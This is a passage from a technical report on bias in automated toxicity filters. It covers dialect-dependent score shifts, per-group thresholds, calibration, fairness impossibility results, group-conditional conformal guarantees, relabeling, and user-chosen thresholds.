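Outsiders can measure bias in a closed service but often can't find its cause. Hartmann and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data or the models' internal calculations, and they had to pay for some of the queries. Their analysis of individual words alone took two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and Microsoft. Audit results can also become outdated. OpenAI has since replaced the model they tested, and Perspective is about to close.

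Laws don't necessarily give auditors the access they need. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw doesn't have the same obligation, even though Google owns it. Auditors can download guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma and examine their scores directly, though they still may not know who labeled the training data.

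## Whether one threshold can serve every group and language

Some gaps between groups disappear when the operator changes the threshold for one group. Others remain because the scorer ranks one group's text inaccurately, or because offensive text is rarer in one group than in another, so the filter cannot meet some standards of equal treatment at the same time.

### Shifted scores

Suppose a scorer reports log-odds, so a score can be any number. In group A, the scores of acceptable texts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of offensive texts follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2. Group B is a dialect in which all text scores 0.5 higher, so its means are 0.5 and 2.5.

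| Group | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 6.7% | 69% |
| B | 1.5 | 15.9% | 84% |
| B | 2.0 | 6.7% | 69% |

The scorer ranks texts equally well in both groups, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 in each. At a shared threshold of 1.5, however, the filter flags acceptable text in B more than twice as often as in A. Raising the threshold to 2.0 for B alone removes this gap. Raising it for both groups leaves a gap because A's false positive rate also falls, to 2.3%. It also lowers A's recall to 50%.

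The correction also has a drawback for B. The filter now misses 31% of offensive text in the dialect, up from 16%, and the people who read that text may well speak the dialect themselves. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* warns that making a filter less sensitive to a dialect also leaves the dialect's speakers less protected.

Real scorers show similar patterns. In *How AI Fails*, toxic-bert had a higher false positive rate for African American English at nearly every threshold. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on hate speech and on replies that quote hate to oppose it. The model wrongly flagged more of these replies for some target groups than for others. It also caught more of the real hate against those groups, as we would expect if their scores were shifted upward.

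The results in *Not Safe for All* can help distinguish a shift in scores from poor ranking. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts for image generators in five dialects, then ran NSFW-T, an open classifier with a threshold of 0.5, on every version. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, estimates how many standard deviations separate the average scores of harmless and harmful prompts, assuming bell curves like those above.

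| Variety of English | False positive rate | Recall | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 1.6 |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 1.6 |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 0.9 |

African American English resembles group B, so a higher threshold could bring both rates close to those for Standard American English. A higher threshold would work less well for Chicano English, because harmless prompts scored much higher and harmful ones only slightly higher. A threshold that brought its false positive rate back to 15.6% would cut recall to about 44%.

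OpenAI's moderation service caught 3 percentage points fewer harmful prompts in African American English than in Standard American English, so it needs a lower threshold for African American English.

Poor ranking is common across languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* compared five open systems with individual native speakers in 11 languages, using hateful statements and harmless ones that resemble them. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two kinds of statement less well than the native speakers did. The comparison used the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on any single threshold, so changing the threshold would not fix the poor separation. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

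### When offensive text is rarer in one group

Differences in prevalence cause a conflict that even a well-calibrated scorer can't avoid. Let p be a group's prevalence, TPR (the true positive rate) the filter's recall and PPV (positive predictive value) its precision. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Suppose a filter has 80% precision and 80% recall on each of two groups of 10,000 statements. If 10% of the first group's statements are offensive, the filter catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 200 of the 9,000 acceptable ones, or 2.2%. If 2% of the second group's statements are offensive, it catches 160 and wrongly flags 40 of the 9,800 acceptable ones, or 0.4%. If the filter instead had 80% recall and a 2.2% false positive rate in both groups, its precision in the second group would fall to 42%.

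In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Critics had shown that it wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true, which was possible because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. When prevalence differs between two groups and an imperfect tool has the same precision for both, it can't also have the same false positive rate and the same recall for both.

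Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that scores can meet three conditions at once only if offensive items are equally common in both groups or prediction is perfect. The conditions are that the scores are calibrated within each group, that the average score of offensive items is the same in both groups, and that the average score of acceptable items is also the same in both groups.

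The reason is short. Let x be the average score of offensive items and y that of acceptable ones. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its prevalence, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to:

y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p)

If two groups have the same x and y but different p, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can nearly hold only if the groups have nearly equal prevalence or prediction is nearly perfect.

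An operator whose groups differ in prevalence therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most. But differences in prevalence don't explain every gap that an audit finds. If half of each group's text in a test set is offensive, prevalence is equal and can't explain any difference in error rates. In ordinary chatbot output, the unavoidable gap can also be very small. With prevalences of 0.5% and 0.1%, and 80% precision and recall in both groups, the false positive rates are 0.10% and 0.02%. A gap of nine percentage points, like the one between A and B, would point to a problem with the scorer.

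### One threshold or several

Corbett-Davies and Goel make the main case for a single threshold in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They argue that decision-makers should estimate each case's risk as accurately as possible and treat equally risky cases alike. If each kind of error does the same harm in every group, a filter should treat text with a 30% chance of being offensive the same way in all of them. Error rates can still differ between groups, because one may have more borderline text than another.

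*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of equalizing false positive rates between two groups, using calibrated scores and prevalences of 50% and 30%. With a threshold of 0.5 for both groups, precision is similar, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 makes the false positive rates nearly equal but reduces that group's precision to about 54%. A filter with these thresholds would withhold a statement from the second group that had a 35% chance of being offensive, but show one from the first group that had a 45% chance.

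Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue for separate thresholds. They want a person's group to affect the decision only through the outcome the score is meant to predict. For text filtering, this means a harmless sentence in a dialect shouldn't be more likely to be removed because other people write more insults in that dialect. Their method adjusts the thresholds after training, and they argue that it gives the decision-maker a reason to improve the scorer, since the decision-maker bears more of the harm from poor predictions.

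A common threshold is unfair if the labels behind the probabilities are biased, and Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that this problem has no easy solution. Calibrated scores can also be crude, such as when every text in a dialect gets the same score.

If a scorer works better in English than in Burmese, equalizing both the false positive rate and recall means deliberately making the filter less accurate in English. Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker standard, which equalizes error rates only among people who deserve the favorable outcome. For someone whose text a filter checks, the favorable outcome is having it shown, so this standard would equalize only false positive rates.

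The two sides agree about the simple case where one group's scores are shifted relative to the other's. If half the text in each group is offensive, a score of 1.5 in A and 2.0 in B both mean a 73% chance of being offensive. Using a single probability threshold therefore requires a different raw-score threshold for each group, and those thresholds also equalize the error rates.

The disagreement begins when prevalence differs. If 10% of A's text and 2% of B's text is offensive, text scoring at A's threshold of 1.5 has a 23% probability of being offensive. Using the same probability in B requires a threshold of 2.85, which gives a false positive rate of 0.9% and recall of only 36%. Supporters of equal error rates would keep B's threshold at 2.0 and its recall at 69%. A threshold of 2.0 protects B's readers much better but withholds some statements that would be shown in A with the same probability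 of being offensive.

### Separate thresholds and calibration

An operator can choose a threshold for each language or group from its own labeled sample, or fit a separate calibration curve to each and apply one threshold to the calibrated scores. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) found that adjusting decisions worked better when the scores were already calibrated, though its tests included predicting income and occupation but not offensiveness.

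Both methods depend on knowing which group a text belongs to. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the standard method assumes this information is correct. Software can usually identify the language of a reply, but dialect is harder, and a model's reply has no human speaker whose background could help identify it. The user's dialect may differ from the reply's, as when someone writes in African American English and gets an answer in Standard American English, or when a novelist who doesn't speak African American English asks for dialogue in it.

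Suppose a detector recognizes 70% of B's text and misclassifies 5% of A's text as B's, and its errors are unrelated to the scores. With a threshold of 1.5 for text classified as A's and 2.0 for text classified as B's, the false positive rates would be 6.5% for A and 9.4% for B, so the detector would close about two thirds of the gap between the groups. Users could also exploit separate thresholds by asking for an insult in the dialect with the most permissive threshold.

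An operator should also check what caused a gap between groups before setting separate thresholds. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 false positives about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for certain groups. When the researchers compared groups on the same sentence templates, the gaps in false positives mostly disappeared, but the gaps in missed hate remained. Raising the threshold for all text about Black people would therefore let through more hate against them to fix errors that mostly involve reclaimed slurs.

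Groups also overlap, since a sentence can mention both Muslims and women. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that for several fairness rules, the best decision needs only one adjustable number per group, even when groups intersect. It starts from multicalibrated scores, which are calibrated within many overlapping groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration and a method that repeatedly looks for a group whose scores are wrong and corrects them, with almost no loss of accuracy.

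*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) points out that multicalibration can require a lot of data and computation. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary calibration sometimes gives better results across groups than setting aside training data for a separate correction. An operator can therefore start with ordinary calibration and check the result in each group.

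### A guarantee for each group

The conformal methods described earlier limit the average risk, so a filter can meet its limit overall while exceeding it for one language. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold for each group in a hierarchy. For a filter, the levels might be all text, then language, then dialect. The system tries the most specific threshold first and falls back on a broader one if necessary. The method divides the permitted chance of failure among the groups so that all the guarantees hold at the same time.

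Salem and colleagues compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for each group, using multiple-choice questions and language models that could decline to answer. When the mix of groups changed, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. With group thresholds, two of the three models never exceeded the limit in 500 trials on one test, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder test, one of these two models declined every question and the other slightly exceeded the limit.

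Small groups are the main obstacle because they may have too few labeled statements. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that, in every one of five groups, at most 1% of shown statements are offensive. If the 5% chance of error is split evenly, each group needs 99% confidence, which takes at least 459 labeled statements, none of them offensive. If there were only one group, it would need at least 299. Salem and colleagues left out any group with fewer than 30 examples, so its members had to rely on the threshold for a larger group.

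Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, explain that no method can give a useful exact guarantee for every possible prompt without strong assumptions about the data. Their method instead gives guarantees for chosen groups and lets the guaranteed level vary. For an answer about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee of no errors required deleting nearly all the text, while a 63% guarantee kept most of it. They name toxic content as another possible use but tested only factual accuracy. A filter could avoid withholding too much text in a difficult language this way, but that language's speakers would get a weaker guarantee.

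### Retraining and relabeling

Improving the scorer avoids having to identify the group of each new text. *Not Safe for All* retrained NSFW-T's underlying model on equal amounts of text from Standard American English and the five dialects, which removed the gap without increasing the total training data. Most of the benefit came from showing the model the dialects more often, not from a training objective that focuses on the worst-performing group. Because balanced data is difficult to collect for less common dialects, the paper also tested repeating the available dialect examples more often during training.

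More examples won't help if their labels are biased. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on 86,000 labeled tweets and compared several ways of reducing bias. The table shows false positive rates for tweets that a program identified as African American English.

| Training method | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% |
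| Discouraging the use of dialect as a clue | 16.1% |
| Training on the hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% |
| Correcting labels using dialect translations | 12.7% |

In the last method, GPT-3 took tweets in African American English that raters had labeled toxic and translated them into English associated with white users. If a classifier classified the translation as harmless, the researchers changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 labels, or 12% of the toxic labels in that dialect. Three of the researchers reviewed 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

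They also tested the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their race. Classifiers trained the ordinary way flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American users and 7.2% of those by white users. After relabeling, the figures were 10.6% and 6.9%, so the gap narrowed from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. Training on the hardest tweets barely changed the gap. The test tweets had no toxicity labels, so part of the remaining gap could reflect real differences in content.

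Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3's translations in a real system and recommend recruiting raters who speak the dialect. Telling raters about the dialect, as Sap, Card and colleagues did in their experiment, is cheaper, but speakers of the dialect are better able to recognize both harmless phrases and insults that outsiders would miss.

### Thresholds chosen by users

A chatbot's reply usually has one immediate reader, so that person could choose how strict the filter should be. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans rate 20 social media comments each. Accuracy rose from 37% with the best shared threshold for Perspective's scores to 68% with the best threshold for each person. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped much less, with accuracy ranging from 36% for race to 44% for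 age.

This probably exaggerates the benefit of personal thresholds. The researchers chose each threshold to maximize F1, which led the shared filter to flag nearly everything. Their figures imply that participants wanted to remove only about a third of the comments, so a filter that flagged nothing would have been correct about 66% of the time. They also don't describe testing the personal thresholds separately on new comments, and with only 20 ratings, a threshold could fit someone's answers partly by chance.

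Another approach changes what the model writes. In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) estimated people's sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity from their ratings of chatbot replies, then compared seven ways of adapting a model's output. Each method brought the output's toxicity scores 28% to 47% closer to those of the replies people preferred. However, the method with the largest improvement mostly made the text milder for everyone, and results varied across demographic groups. The researchers used Perspective both to estimate sensitivity and to score the output, so the experiment doesn't show that users would find the replies less offensive.

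A community could also choose a shared threshold, for example on a forum where members use reclaimed slurs. But whoever chooses it, a threshold can't change the order in which the scorer ranks texts. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although every rater found it harmless. A user who wanted to see that comment would need a threshold above 0.83, and would then also see every insult that scored lower.
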